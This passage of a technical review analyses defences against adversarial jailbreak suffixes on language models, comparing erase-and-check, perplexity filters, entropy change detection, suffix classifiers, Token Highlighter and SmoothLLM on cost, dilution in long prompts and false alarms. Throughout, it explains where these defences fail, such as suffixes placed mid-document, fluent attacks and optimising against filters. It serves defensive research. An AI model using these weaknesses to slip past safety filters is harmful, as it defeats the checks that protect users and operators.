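Each round of GreedyEC takes about n calls for an n-token prompt. Nine rounds on the 36-token prompt take up to 289 calls, far more than the 21 that suffix mode needs while keeping its guarantee. GreedyEC presumably still runs quickly because the chip processes all the versions in a round together. It saves calls only compared with the more general modes. For a 1,000-token prompt, it needs up to 8,965 calls, a little under half as many as insertion mode with d = 20. Longer attacks may also need more rounds, since nine deletions would remove only 3% of a 300-token addition.

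GreedyEC is more prone to false alarms because it picks whichever deletion makes a prompt look most harmful, even if the prompt is harmless. It blocked just under 4% of harmless prompts at worst, compared with about 2% for the full suffix procedure. More rounds don't bring it closer to a guarantee, because no later round can put back a word of the harmful request that an early round deleted.

GradEC treats the deletions as an optimisation problem. Each token gets a mask value of 1 if it is kept or 0 if it is deleted. Erase-and-check in infusion mode in effect tries every permitted combination of zeros and ones and checks whether the filter labels any of the resulting prompts "harmful". GradEC instead allows values between 0 and 1, so a token can be partly deleted. It then uses the filter's gradients, which indicate how a small change in each value would affect the result, to adjust all the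 values at once towards a "harmful" label.

A partly deleted token isn't real text, so after each step GradEC rounds the values to 0 or 1 and runs the filter on the remaining tokens. After 100 steps it detected 76% of the attacks, the lowest rate of the three, and took up to 0.4 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues reported no false alarm rate for it. GradEC needs access to the filter's internal calculations, so it can't be used with a filter that the defender can reach only through a company's online service.

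GradEC's number of steps doesn't have to grow with n, which is one advantage for long prompts. Each step adjusts every mask value, whether there are 36 or 6,000. But 100 steps missed about a quarter of the attacks at 36 tokens, which already allow 69 billion combinations of zeros and ones. It is unknown whether 100 steps would find anything useful among 6,000 tokens.

### Later ways to reduce the calls

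Most of the later ideas that could help come from related problems, such as finding instructions hidden in documents or monitoring a chatbot's answers as it writes them.

One shortcut is to skip some deletion lengths. Pratap and colleagues deleted only 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, or about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average. The full suffix procedure would have needed 199 calls to cover the same range. But Kumar and colleagues' proof of the certificate no longer applies when lengths are skipped. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens, which may stop every two-token suffix but still fail against a one-token suffix. A guarantee for suffixes up to some length therefore has to hold at every shorter length too.

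A defender could skip deletion lengths at regular intervals and still get a weaker guarantee. If d is 20, deleting 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens takes five calls instead of 21. If the suffix has 17 tokens, deleting 20 removes all of it and the last three tokens of the request. For any suffix of up to 20 tokens, one of the five versions removes the whole suffix and at most four tokens of the request. The certified detection rate is then the filter's lowest detection rate on requests with zero to four tokens cut from the end, which the defender can measure without any attacks. In insertion mode, the same five-token spacing reduces the calls for a 1,000-token prompt from 19,811 to about 1,000, but the request can lose up to four tokens on each side of the added text. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the filter recognises incomplete requests.

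Cutting only at the ends of sentences would require even fewer checks. *SentGuard* (2026) uses this approach to monitor a chatbot's answers, checking once per sentence instead of once per token. In a prompt, however, the attacker controls the punctuation and can write a suffix that continues the last sentence of the request. No sentence then ends where the request does, so the defender never checks the request alone.

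Binary search looks even more attractive. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) use it in *PromptLocate* to find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. They object to searching word by word because it takes many detector calls and the detector's errors accumulate. Their method divides the document into segments and finds the shortest opening section that the detector flags. Each call halves the range of possibilities, so a thousand segments take about ten calls.

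The search works only if, once one opening section is flagged, every longer one is flagged too. That is a reasonable assumption for a detector of hidden instructions. A suffix tuned against a safety filter breaks it, because the filter flags the request alone but passes it with the suffix attached. If the first section tested ends inside the suffix, the filter passes it, and the search moves on to longer sections, away from the request.

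Running many versions of a prompt at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. *UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that masks random words in copies of a prompt and measures how much the chatbot's predictions change. By default, it makes twice as many copies as the prompt has words. Processing the copies together with the answer cut the running time by more than half, but every copy still needs computation and memory. On a chip with room for 64 versions at once, the 531 calls for the 36-token prompt would take nine rounds, and the 19,811 calls for the 1,000-token prompt would take 310.

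In suffix mode, software can avoid most of the repeated work by storing the model's calculations and reusing them. Every shortened version is an opening section of the same prompt, and models such as Llama 2 read from left to right, so their calculations for the first 16 tokens are the same whatever follows. According to *QuadSentinel*, this reuse reduces the time for adding Δ tokens to a text of n tokens from about (n + Δ)² to about nΔ. DistilBERT can't benefit because it reads in both directions, so a deletion at the end changes its calculations for the whole text.

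*PGuard* (2026) extends the idea with a guardrail that uses the chatbot's own internal calculations. At each token of the chatbot's answer, the guardrail scores the risk of all the text so far, without running a separate filter. Such a guardrail could also score every opening section of a prompt in one pass. If it scored the bare request as harmful at the request's last token, nothing after that token could change the score. Kumar and colleagues' proof would then apply to suffixes of any length, and the defender would no longer need to choose d.

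A single pass would still leave the problem of false alarms, because a 6,000-token prompt would get 6,000 scores, any of which could block it. *Kelp* (2025) describes the same problem in monitoring answers, where one false positive is enough to stop a reply. To reduce these errors, it trains the guardrail to give low scores to the first tokens of an answer and to match the correct label at the end. If a prompt opens with a harmful request, that training could suppress the high scores the defender needs to detect it.

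Adding a second model might work better. *PGuard* also supports a setup in which the faster guardrail scores everything and passes only flagged content to a slower model that reasons about it. Erase-and-check would then block a prompt only when both models flag the same version of it. This would reduce false alarms with little extra computation, but the certified detection rate would fall to the share of bare requests that both models flag.

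Scoring every opening section of a prompt in one pass helps only when the added text comes after the request. If the attacker puts it first, every opening section that contains the request also contains the added text, so the request is never scored alone. Storing calculations helps less in insertion mode, because the model has to reprocess everything after the deleted block. Storage still saves about half of the processing on average, but the number of versions grows with the length of the prompt.

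## Can the added text be located in a single pass?

Erase-and-check needs so many filter calls because the defender doesn't know which tokens the attacker added. If the defender could find those tokens first, it might be enough to delete them and call the filter once more. Nonsense text has high perplexity, which is an obvious clue to its location, and a language model can measure perplexity in a single pass over the prompt.

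### Perplexity and dilution

The negative natural logarithm of a token's probability measures how surprising the token is, in units called nats. A token with a 5% probability scores about 3 nats, and one with a 0.1% probability scores about 7. Perplexity is the exponential of the average score over all n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. The simplest perplexity filter, one of the first defences against GCG, blocks any prompt above a fixed threshold.

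Suppose ordinary text averages 3 nats per token and a 20-token suffix averages 7. Without the suffix, a prompt's perplexity is about 20 at any length. Each of the suffix's 20 tokens adds 4 nats above the ordinary average, so a prompt of n tokens, including the suffix, averages 3 + 80/n nats per token. Perplexity is then about 185 for a 36-token prompt, but only 22 for a 1,000-token prompt.

Real GCG suffixes are usually more surprising than this. According to *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), AdvBench requests have perplexities between about 5.6 and 320, while most GCG prompts exceed 6,000. The 36-token prompt would reach a perplexity of 6,000 if its suffix averaged about 13 nats per token. After 1,000 ordinary tokens, the same suffix would raise the perplexity only to about 25, well within the range of the AdvBench requests alone. *LatentBreak*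 (2025) describes a real case where a suffix of about 25 tokens had little effect on the average because it came with a template of about 500 tokens.

Using a lower threshold for long prompts, whose average scores vary less, doesn't help enough. If the scores of ordinary tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the total for a prompt of n tokens varies by about 3√n nats. That is 18 nats for 36 tokens, 95 for 1,000 and 232 for 6,000. The example suffix adds 80 nats, which is well above the normal variation for the shortest prompt but below it for the other two. Differences in subject and language make real prompts vary even more.

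### Checking the prompt in windows

The usual remedy is to divide the prompt into short windows, such as blocks of 10 tokens, and judge it by the window with the highest perplexity. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one 10-token window, wherever the windows begin. In the example, that window has a perplexity of about 1,100 however long the prompt is.

One pass of the model gives the scores for every window. But each added window is another chance of a false alarm, as each added check is in erase-and-check. The table is based on the assumption that each window of a harmless prompt has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm.

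| Prompt length | Whole-prompt perplexity with the suffix | 10-token windows | Chance of a false alarm from the windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 tokens | 185 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 tokens | 22 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 6,000 tokens | 20.4 | 600 | 45% |

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter with five small open models. They set each threshold at the highest value that any AdvBench request reached, so all the bare requests passed. The whole-prompt filter caught every GCG prompt with four of the models and 99% with the fifth. The windowed filter caught them all. The suffixes were 20 tokens long and the AdvBench requests were short, so there was very little dilution.

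On AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of prompts and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered dropping about one in ten harmless prompts untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

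In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested perplexity filters on malicious instructions planted in emails. Against an attack that produces strings of random-looking tokens, the filter worked best when it measured perplexity over windows of 20 tokens. It caught 81% of the attacks with no false alarms on a set of harmless emails, or 90.5% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

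Scoring only the email kept the rest of the conversation from diluting the signal. This is possible only when the system knows which text came from outside, so it isn't an option when a user pastes a document, a request and a suffix into one message.

Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity, so there may be no threshold and window size that suits every topic. This is a serious problem for long prompts, because many of the longest are programming requests. A 20,000-token request has 2,000 windows of 10 tokens. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 86%, and the rate is likely to be higher for windows full of code.

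Fluent attacks are a separate difficulty. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded more than 90% of the time, and two of the three attacks in that test were in natural language. When Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity detector on fluent jailbreaks, it flagged none of 3,000 records. An attacker can also largely defeat a perplexity filter by optimising against it. Chen and colleagues reduced the robustness of one such filter to 0% on three models this way.

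### Keeping a running total

The best window length depends on the length of the suffix. If a 20-token window covers 10 suffix tokens and 10 ordinary ones, its average in the example is 5 nats instead of 7. A very short window avoids this, but a single rare word can trigger it. Jain and colleagues found that a 10-token window worked best on average against suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, but a defender doesn't know the suffix length in advance.

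A detector can also work token by token. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes an early version, which uses a language model's next-token probabilities to identify the adversarial tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, instead look for the point in the text where entropy changes. Entropy is how uncertain the model is about the next token before reading it. Even a fluent suffix can have high entropy if the text could plausibly continue in many ways.

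Their detector, CPD Online, takes its baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. It calculates how far each user token's entropy lies above or below the median for the system prompt, in units of the normal spread. This value, Zₜ for token t, feeds a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The constant k, called the slack, is subtracted at every step. The total climbs over a long run of high values and returns to zero after a run of low ones, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. If k is 0, a 20-token suffix that averages one unit above the baseline adds 20 to the total, whether 16 or 5,980 ordinary tokens came before it. To estimate where the suffix starts, the detector goes back to the last time the total was zero.

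Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 suffix attacks from five families, including GCG and several methods that produce fluent text. They chose 1,012 harmless prompts that matched the fluent attacks in perplexity, so whole-prompt perplexity did no better than chance. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and flagging every prompt in this test would score 0.67. On the smaller Llama 2 model, CPD scored 0.82 and the best windowed filter scored 0.74. CPD also scored higher on four of the other five models and almost the same on Vicuna-7B.

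The detector was better at finding the suffix than the windowed filters were. On Llama 2, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks where the alarm came inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the filters, and it never raised an alarm before the suffix began. The other 20.4% of flagged prompts were harmless, which implies that the detector flagged roughly a fifth of all the harmless prompts in the test. Those prompts were deliberately difficult, but this is still far too many to block.

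CPD's advantage over windows may also depend on knowing the attacks in advance. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, CPD at its standard setting did no better than the best windows. It did slightly better than them with k at −0.5, a more sensitive setting outside the method's usual form.

Long prompts could also cause more false alarms. In the main experiments, k was zero. If ordinary tokens also average exactly zero, the total behaves like a random walk that can't go below zero, and its typical peak grows with the square root of the prompt's length. The peak would be about 13 times as high in a 6,000-token prompt as in a 36-token one. A positive k slows this growth considerably, but setting it to 0.5 lowered the F1 score on every model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that the total often returned to zero on harmless prompts,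 which suggests the problem is smaller in practice. Their main results don't separate long prompts from short ones.

A defender could speed up erase-and-check by deleting everything after the estimated starting point and running the safety filter on the rest. That would take one extra filter call instead of 20. If the total was already above zero when the suffix began, the estimate would be too early and the deletion would remove part of the request, so trying several nearby points would be safer. The certificate would no longer hold, because a suffix that doesn't raise the entropy would remain in the prompt.

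Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested using CPD to select which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were attacks, this cut calls to one version of Llama Guard by up to 42% and calls to another by 34%, with no loss in F1. CPD adds almost no computation because it uses probabilities that the chatbot already calculates, while Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt. But a harmful request without a suffix may not trigger CPD, and then only the chatbot's own training can stop it.

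### Classifying each segment

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* trains a classifier to recognise what suffixes look like instead of relying on probabilities. One small model divides the prompt into sentence-like segments, without relying only on punctuation, and a second labels each segment as ordinary or adversarial. The software deletes the adversarial segments and passes the rest to the chatbot, which should then refuse the request that remains. Because the classifier judges each segment separately, a long prompt doesn't dilute the signal.

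The training data paired ordinary instructions with about 419,000 different suffixes, some from GCG and the rest from AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write suffixes. On new examples of the same kind, the classifier had an F1 score of 98.4%. The main tests used harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar collection of 100, with up to 20 AmpleGCG suffixes per request. An attack counted as successful if any of the suffixes for that request worked.

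| Model | Attack success without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2, newer AmpleGCG | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate below 4%, but this is not true of GPT-3.5. The filter removed the whole suffix in 76.4% of cases. In one failure on GPT-3.5, two ordinary-looking words left over from the suffix were enough for the attack to succeed. The method also depends on the chatbot refusing harmful requests that have no suffix. The tests left out Vicuna because it gave harmful answers to 53.5% of such requests.

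The filter did better than a perplexity threshold would against two techniques designed to get past perplexity filters. On a sample of 50 prompts, it reduced their success rates on GPT-3.5 from about 80% to 18% and 16%. But the filter was trained on GCG-style gibberish and, according to the paper, might miss handwritten attacks without a recognisable suffix.

For harmless prompts, the paper reports changes in benchmark scores instead of a false-alarm rate. Scores on mathematics problems and factual questions changed by 1.5% or less. On two tests of everyday reasoning, they fell by 3.0% to 5.1%, a noticeable loss for a defence that should leave these prompts alone. The two models have 387 million parameters in total and need 1.7 gigabytes of memory, so the defence takes few computing resources to run.

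None of these tests included long prompts with suffixes. One of the method's clean-up rules could matter a great deal for such prompts. By default, the software ignores a flagged segment if there is an unflagged segment on each side of it. Suppose a 6,000-token document has 300 segments, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag. Without the rule, the software would delete text from 26% of such documents. With the rule, it would do so in only about 0.2%, because a false flag survives only at the beginning or end of the document, or next to another false flag.

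The rule would control false alarms very well if added text always came at the end. If the attacker's text forms one segment in the middle of a document, the software will discard a correct flag and leave the text in place. The paper justifies the rule by saying that genuine suffixes rarely appear between longer stretches of ordinary text, which was true in its experiments. A defender can turn the rule off, but then the false alarms return.

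### Finding the most influential tokens

A third approach looks for the tokens that most affect the chatbot's reply, whether or not they look strange. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, start from the observation that many jailbreaks work by getting the reply to open with agreement. They calculate the probability that the chatbot will begin with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." They then use gradients to measure how strongly a small change to each token would affect that probability:

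influence of token i = ‖∇ᵢ log P(agreement | prompt)‖

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The defence selects the 25% of tokens with the most influence and weakens them, without deleting them, by multiplying their embeddings by 0.3 on Vicuna or 0.5 on Llama 2. The chatbot then answers the modified prompt.

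The tests used 100 AdvBench requests and six kinds of attack, including GCG, role-plays and prompts rewritten by other language models. Token Highlighter reduced the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 73% to 14.2%. Gradient Cuff, the best of the other defences that preserved answer quality, reduced it to 24.3%. Llama 2 was harder to attack, and every defence brought the rate close to zero. When attackers knew how Token Highlighter worked, their success rate on Vicuna rose by at most 10 percentage points.

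In the GCG examples that Hu and colleagues examined, all the tokens the method selected were in the suffix. In the 36-token prompt, 25% is nine tokens, fewer than half of the suffix, but damaging part of a GCG suffix is often enough to stop the attack. In harmless questions, the method tended to select punctuation marks or words such as "How" and "Please", which may explain why the answers stayed useful.

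Hu and colleagues measured the effect on harmless prompts by the AlpacaEval win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the chatbot's answers to reference answers. An experiment that combined Token Highlighter with a safety reminder in the system prompt shows the trade-off most clearly. The reminder alone gave a win rate of 68.4% and an attack success rate of 42.7%. Adding Token Highlighter with a multiplier of 0.5 lowered these to 65.3% and 36.2%. A multiplier of 0.3 cut the attack success rate to 2.3%, but the win rate fell to 53.6%.

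They also ran erase-and-check with the protected chatbot as its own safety filter, and found that it blocked too many harmless prompts for the chatbot to remain useful. Kumar and colleagues got much better results on easier prompts.

Token Highlighter needs one extra forward pass and one backward pass through the model, regardless of the number of tokens. But each pass takes longer on a longer prompt, and the backward pass needs extra memory. The defender also needs access to the model's internal calculations.

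The fixed 25% is a greater concern for long prompts. In a 6,000-token prompt, the defence weakens 1,500 tokens, even if the prompt is harmless. Those 1,500 can include a 20-token suffix without a very precise ranking, but they could also include important names, numbers or pieces of code. A smaller percentage would do less damage but require a better ranking. The experiments included many-shot attacks, which put a series of invented conversations before the harmful request and can be very long. Hu and colleagues gave only the average over all six attacks, so it isn't clear how well the method handled these prompts.

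Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025), in *Explain-Delete-Defend*, apply the same idea to erase-and-check. They rank tokens by Shapley value, a game-theory estimate of how much each token contributes to a result, and delete the highest-ranked tokens all at once. The paper deserves less weight than the larger studies because it appeared at a minor venue and, in particular, because some of its claims don't fit the method.

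Their first version searches for the tokens that make the DistilBERT filter classify a prompt as safe, deletes them and runs the filter again. On AdvBench requests with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it detected about 75% of attacks when it deleted 55% of the prompt. RandEC, which uses random sampling, had detected more than 90%.

The second version works without a safety filter. It deletes the tokens that most influence Vicuna's answer and has Vicuna answer the rest of the prompt. Deleting 5% of the tokens reduced harmful answers from 100% to 20%, and deleting 20% reduced them to about 5%. In the 36-token prompt, that is about two and seven tokens respectively, which is more evidence that GCG suffixes break easily.

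Djema and colleagues say that the top 5% of tokens contained all 20 suffix tokens on average, which is impossible because 5% of a 36-token prompt is about two tokens. They also report that the figure falls as they include more tokens, but the share of the suffix found cannot fall when tokens are added. They probably measured the share of selected tokens that came from the suffix, which is a different result, though still a good one.

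The claim that the first version takes only two forward passes leaves out the evaluations needed to estimate the Shapley values. The sampling procedure in the paper compares the model's output with and without a token, which takes two evaluations per sample. With ten samples per token, the 36-token prompt would need 720 evaluations, far more than the 21 filter calls of full erase-and-check in suffix mode. A 1,000-token prompt would need 20,000 evaluations, about as many as full insertion mode, which provides a guarantee that the first version lacks.

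Djema and colleagues did not test harmless prompts or long ones, and their best deletion rate for the first version probably reflects how short their prompts were. In the 36-token prompt, deleting 55% removes 20 tokens, which is the length of the suffix. In a 1,000-token prompt, the same rate would delete 550 tokens to remove a 20-token suffix.

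## Does random perturbation avoid the dependence on length?

Erase-and-check must try more deletions as a prompt gets longer, unless the added text is known to be at the end. SmoothLLM runs the model on randomly altered copies of the whole prompt instead of searching for the added text. The defender fixes the number of copies in advance, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes no more runs than one of 30.

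### The procedure

Robey and colleagues make N copies of the prompt and alter a share q of the characters in each. They tried three kinds of alteration:

- An insertion adds a random character after each of the chosen characters.
- A swap replaces each chosen character with a random one.
- A patch overwrites one unbroken stretch of the prompt with random characters.

The random characters come from a set of 100 letters, digits and symbols. SmoothLLM alters the request as well as the suffix.

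The chatbot answers every copy of the prompt, and a judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers, so with ten copies, five refusals are enough to block the attack.

For GCG, the judge checked only for refusal phrases, so it also counted an answer to a harmless question as a jailbreak. The method still works for harmless questions because the perturbed copies of the question get normal answers, those answers win the vote, and the user receives one of them.

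### Results on GCG and PAIR

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. With q at 10%, just two copies cut the rate on Vicuna to 13.9% with swaps and 39.8% with patches.

PAIR, a harder test, uses one language model to write a persuasive prompt and revise it based on the target's responses. The result is fluent text with no gibberish for random perturbation to break. Robey and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same set of requests, with ten copies and q at 5%.

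| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

SmoothLLM stopped nearly all GCG attacks, but PAIR still worked on about half the requests to Vicuna and a quarter of those to GPT-4. The paper reports a 29-fold reduction in PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5, while the table shows about a sixfold one. The larger figure comes from a chart for which Robey and colleagues tried many values of N and q and plotted the best results. A defender has to choose these settings before seeing the attack, so the table is the better guide.

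Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 95.2% to 8.6%, and PAIR's from 98% to 52%. On Qwen2.5, a newer model, GCG's success rate fell only from 19.4% to 12.0%. The paper doesn't explain why so many of those suffixes still worked.

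An attacker who knows about the defence gains a little in the tests so far. GCG can't be tuned directly against SmoothLLM, because random changes to characters also change how the text splits into tokens, so GCG's gradients no longer match the tokens. Robey and colleagues instead tuned suffixes against a stand-in for SmoothLLM that altered tokens rather than characters, but these suffixes were no stronger than those from ordinary GCG. PAIR needs no gradients, so Lin and colleagues could run it against the defended chatbots, which raised its success rate from 52% to 60% on Vicuna and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5.

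### The cost of N answers

SmoothLLM needs N full answers from the chatbot, one for each perturbed copy of the prompt, regardless of how long the prompt is or how much text the attacker adds. With ten copies of a 6,000-token prompt, the chatbot processes about 60,000 tokens. Erase-and-check in suffix mode processes about twice as many when it erases up to 20 tokens (d = 20), but it can use a small filter instead of the chatbot.

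The copies can run in parallel, so the wait grows slowly as copies are added. On an A100 chip, Vicuna took 3.66 seconds per short prompt with two swapped copies and 4.21 seconds with ten. Longer prompts take up more memory, so fewer copies would fit on the chip at once. Even when they all fit, ten copies take about ten times the computation of an undefended chatbot, for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

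### Damage to ordinary prompts

With swaps at q = 10%, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing a wrong character, and a ten-digit number has a 65% chance. These rates are the same for prompts of any length, but a long document contains more names, figures and lines of code that the answer might depend on. The vote only determines whether the system refuses or answers. If it answers, the user gets the response to one damaged copy, so voting doesn't correct these errors.

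Robey and colleagues describe the loss on ordinary tasks as modest. With 20 copies and q at 5%, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and 64.3% with swaps. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%, which means swaps removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

The paper describes the scores with and without the defence as particularly close on two other tests, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, Llama 2 scored 33.8% undefended and 24.8% with the same swaps, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. On ToxiGen, a two-way classification of toxic text, the undefended models scored only 51.6% and 52.9%, already so close to chance that the defence had little room to lower their scores.

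Tests that require a written answer show a larger loss. Lin and colleagues measured how often models followed checkable instructions, such as writing only in lower case. SmoothLLM reduced this rate from 38.1% to 19.8% on Vicuna, from 61.6% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5 and from 63.2% to 44.0% on GPT-3.5. Erase-and-check reduced it by about as much.

One remedy is to use the altered copies only for the vote and then answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues combined this with a stricter vote and recovered the undefended score on instruction-following at every q they tried, with similar protection against GCG and PAIR. As they describe it, SmoothLLM answers the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. Taken literally, this would release the harmful answer whenever the model had refused the altered copies of a GCG prompt, so the condition is probably reversed. Lin and colleagues give a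 more sensible rule, which answers the original only if most of the altered copies received an answer. Answering the original takes one more run of the model.

Another option is to reword the copies instead of misspelling them. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a third option, RESTA, which leaves the text alone and adds random noise inside the model, to each of ten copies of the prompt's token embeddings. The model predicts the next token of the answer from each copy and outputs the most common prediction. It does this only for the first 20 tokens, then continues from the original prompt.

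Such a short vote can work because a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. The short vote also saves computation. A 500-token answer takes about 680 token predictions with RESTA and 5,000 with SmoothLLM using ten copies. RESTA also doesn't need a judge, but the defender must have access to the model's embeddings.

| Defence on Vicuna | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval win rate | Instructions followed |
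|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, strong noise | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA beats SmoothLLM in every column, but only slightly on instruction following. With weaker noise, its instruction-following score stayed at 44.4% and its AlpacaEval win rate at 60.5%, but the PAIR attack succeeded half the time. The noise in these tests made each embedding longer or shorter without changing its direction, which may preserve more of the token's meaning. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found that disturbing a jailbreak's embeddings was more effective than disturbing its text or the model's middle layers.

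RESTA treats every token of the user's text alike, so a suffix should get the same amount of noise in a long prompt as in a short one. Hase and colleagues didn't break down their results by prompt length or provide a certificate.

### k-instability and the vote formula

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the suffix is what Robey and colleagues call k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters are changed and succeeds if fewer are.

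Let m be the number of characters in the prompt and m_S the number in the suffix. SmoothLLM alters M characters in each copy, where M is q times m, rounded down. The certificate depends on α, the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack.

With swaps, the M positions are a random selection from all m. Let X be the number that land in the suffix. To get exactly i, the selection must contain i of the suffix's m_S characters and M − i of the others. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

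Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

The attack fails if X is at least k, so

α ≈ Pr[X = k] + Pr[X = k + 1] + … + Pr[X = min(M, m_S)]

This is slightly too high, because one random replacement in 100 matches the original character. The exact version multiplies each term by the probability that at least k of the i replacements change the character.

The formula printed in the SmoothLLM paper mistakenly has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i). For a 200-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, the printed formula would make α less than 0.00002 for any k. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* gives the correct count.

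SmoothLLM alters each copy independently, so the number of copies that defeat the attack follows a binomial distribution. The defence succeeds if at least half of them do:

Pr[defence succeeds] = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N

Here ⌈N/2⌉ means N/2 rounded up. With ten copies, the vote turns an α of 0.7 into a 95% chance of success and an α of 0.3 into a 15% chance. Adding copies pushes the success rate towards 100% if α is above one half and towards zero if it is below.

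Lin and colleagues derive a simpler condition that doesn't involve k. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

For ten copies and a 5% chance of failure, the bound requires an α of 0.89. The paper describes the bound as tight, but the binomial formula shows that an α of 0.70 is enough. By either calculation, a vote can't make a defence reliable if it usually fails on a single copy.

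### Swaps and patches in longer prompts

SmoothLLM randomly swaps a fraction q of the characters in each copy of a prompt, so the average number of swaps that hit a suffix of m_S characters is q × m_S, whatever the prompt's length. For example, SmoothLLM might use ten copies with q at 10% against a 100-character suffix that fails once 10 of its characters change (k = 10). In a 200-character prompt, it swaps 20 characters per copy, and half the prompt is suffix, so on average 10 swaps hit the suffix. In a 2,000-character prompt, or about 500 tokens, it swaps 200 characters per copy, but the suffix is only a twentieth of the text, so the average is still 10.

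Dilution therefore does almost no harm to SmoothLLM when it uses swaps. The number of hits varies slightly more in a longer prompt, which lowers α from 0.57 to 0.54, but α would stay at about 0.54 however long the prompt became.

Patches behave very differently. In the 200-character prompt, a patch is 20 characters wide and can start at 181 positions. To overwrite at least 10 characters of the suffix, it has to start at position 91 or later, which leaves 91 positions. In the 2,000-character prompt, the patch is 200 characters wide and can start at 1,801 positions, but still only 91 of them reach far enough into the suffix. In general, for a suffix at the end of a prompt,

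α ≈ (m_S − k + 1) / (m − M + 1)

| | 200 characters | 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Characters altered per copy | 20 | 200 |
| α with swaps | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Defence succeeds, swaps | 79% | 71% |
| α with patches | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Defence succeeds, patches | 63% | 0.007% |

Proposition A.1, in the appendix to the SmoothLLM paper, gives the same values of α for patches, with separate cases for patches narrower and wider than the suffix. For the 200-character prompt, it adds 81 positions where the patch lies wholly inside the suffix and ten where it overlaps the start. For the 2,000-character prompt, it adds one position for each overlap from 10 to 100 characters. The printed formula for wide patches counts the overlap down from M when it should start from m_S, but the difference is too small to show here.

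Patches would still work poorly if the suffix were more fragile. Even if changing one character broke the attack, α would be only 0.06 in the longer prompt, because most patches miss the suffix entirely. If the suffix were in the middle, a patch could overlap it from either side, and α would be 0.16, which is still far too low. An average request has about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 characters. In a prompt of that length, a patch would damage a suffix at the end enough to break the attack in only 0.4% of copies.

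Defenders therefore face a trade-off, because patches did less harm than swaps on ordinary tasks. A patch leaves most sentences untouched, which helps preserve the answers but also causes it to miss the suffix.

The experiments didn't reveal the problem because the suffix made up more than half of a typical prompt, so a patch was very likely to overlap it.

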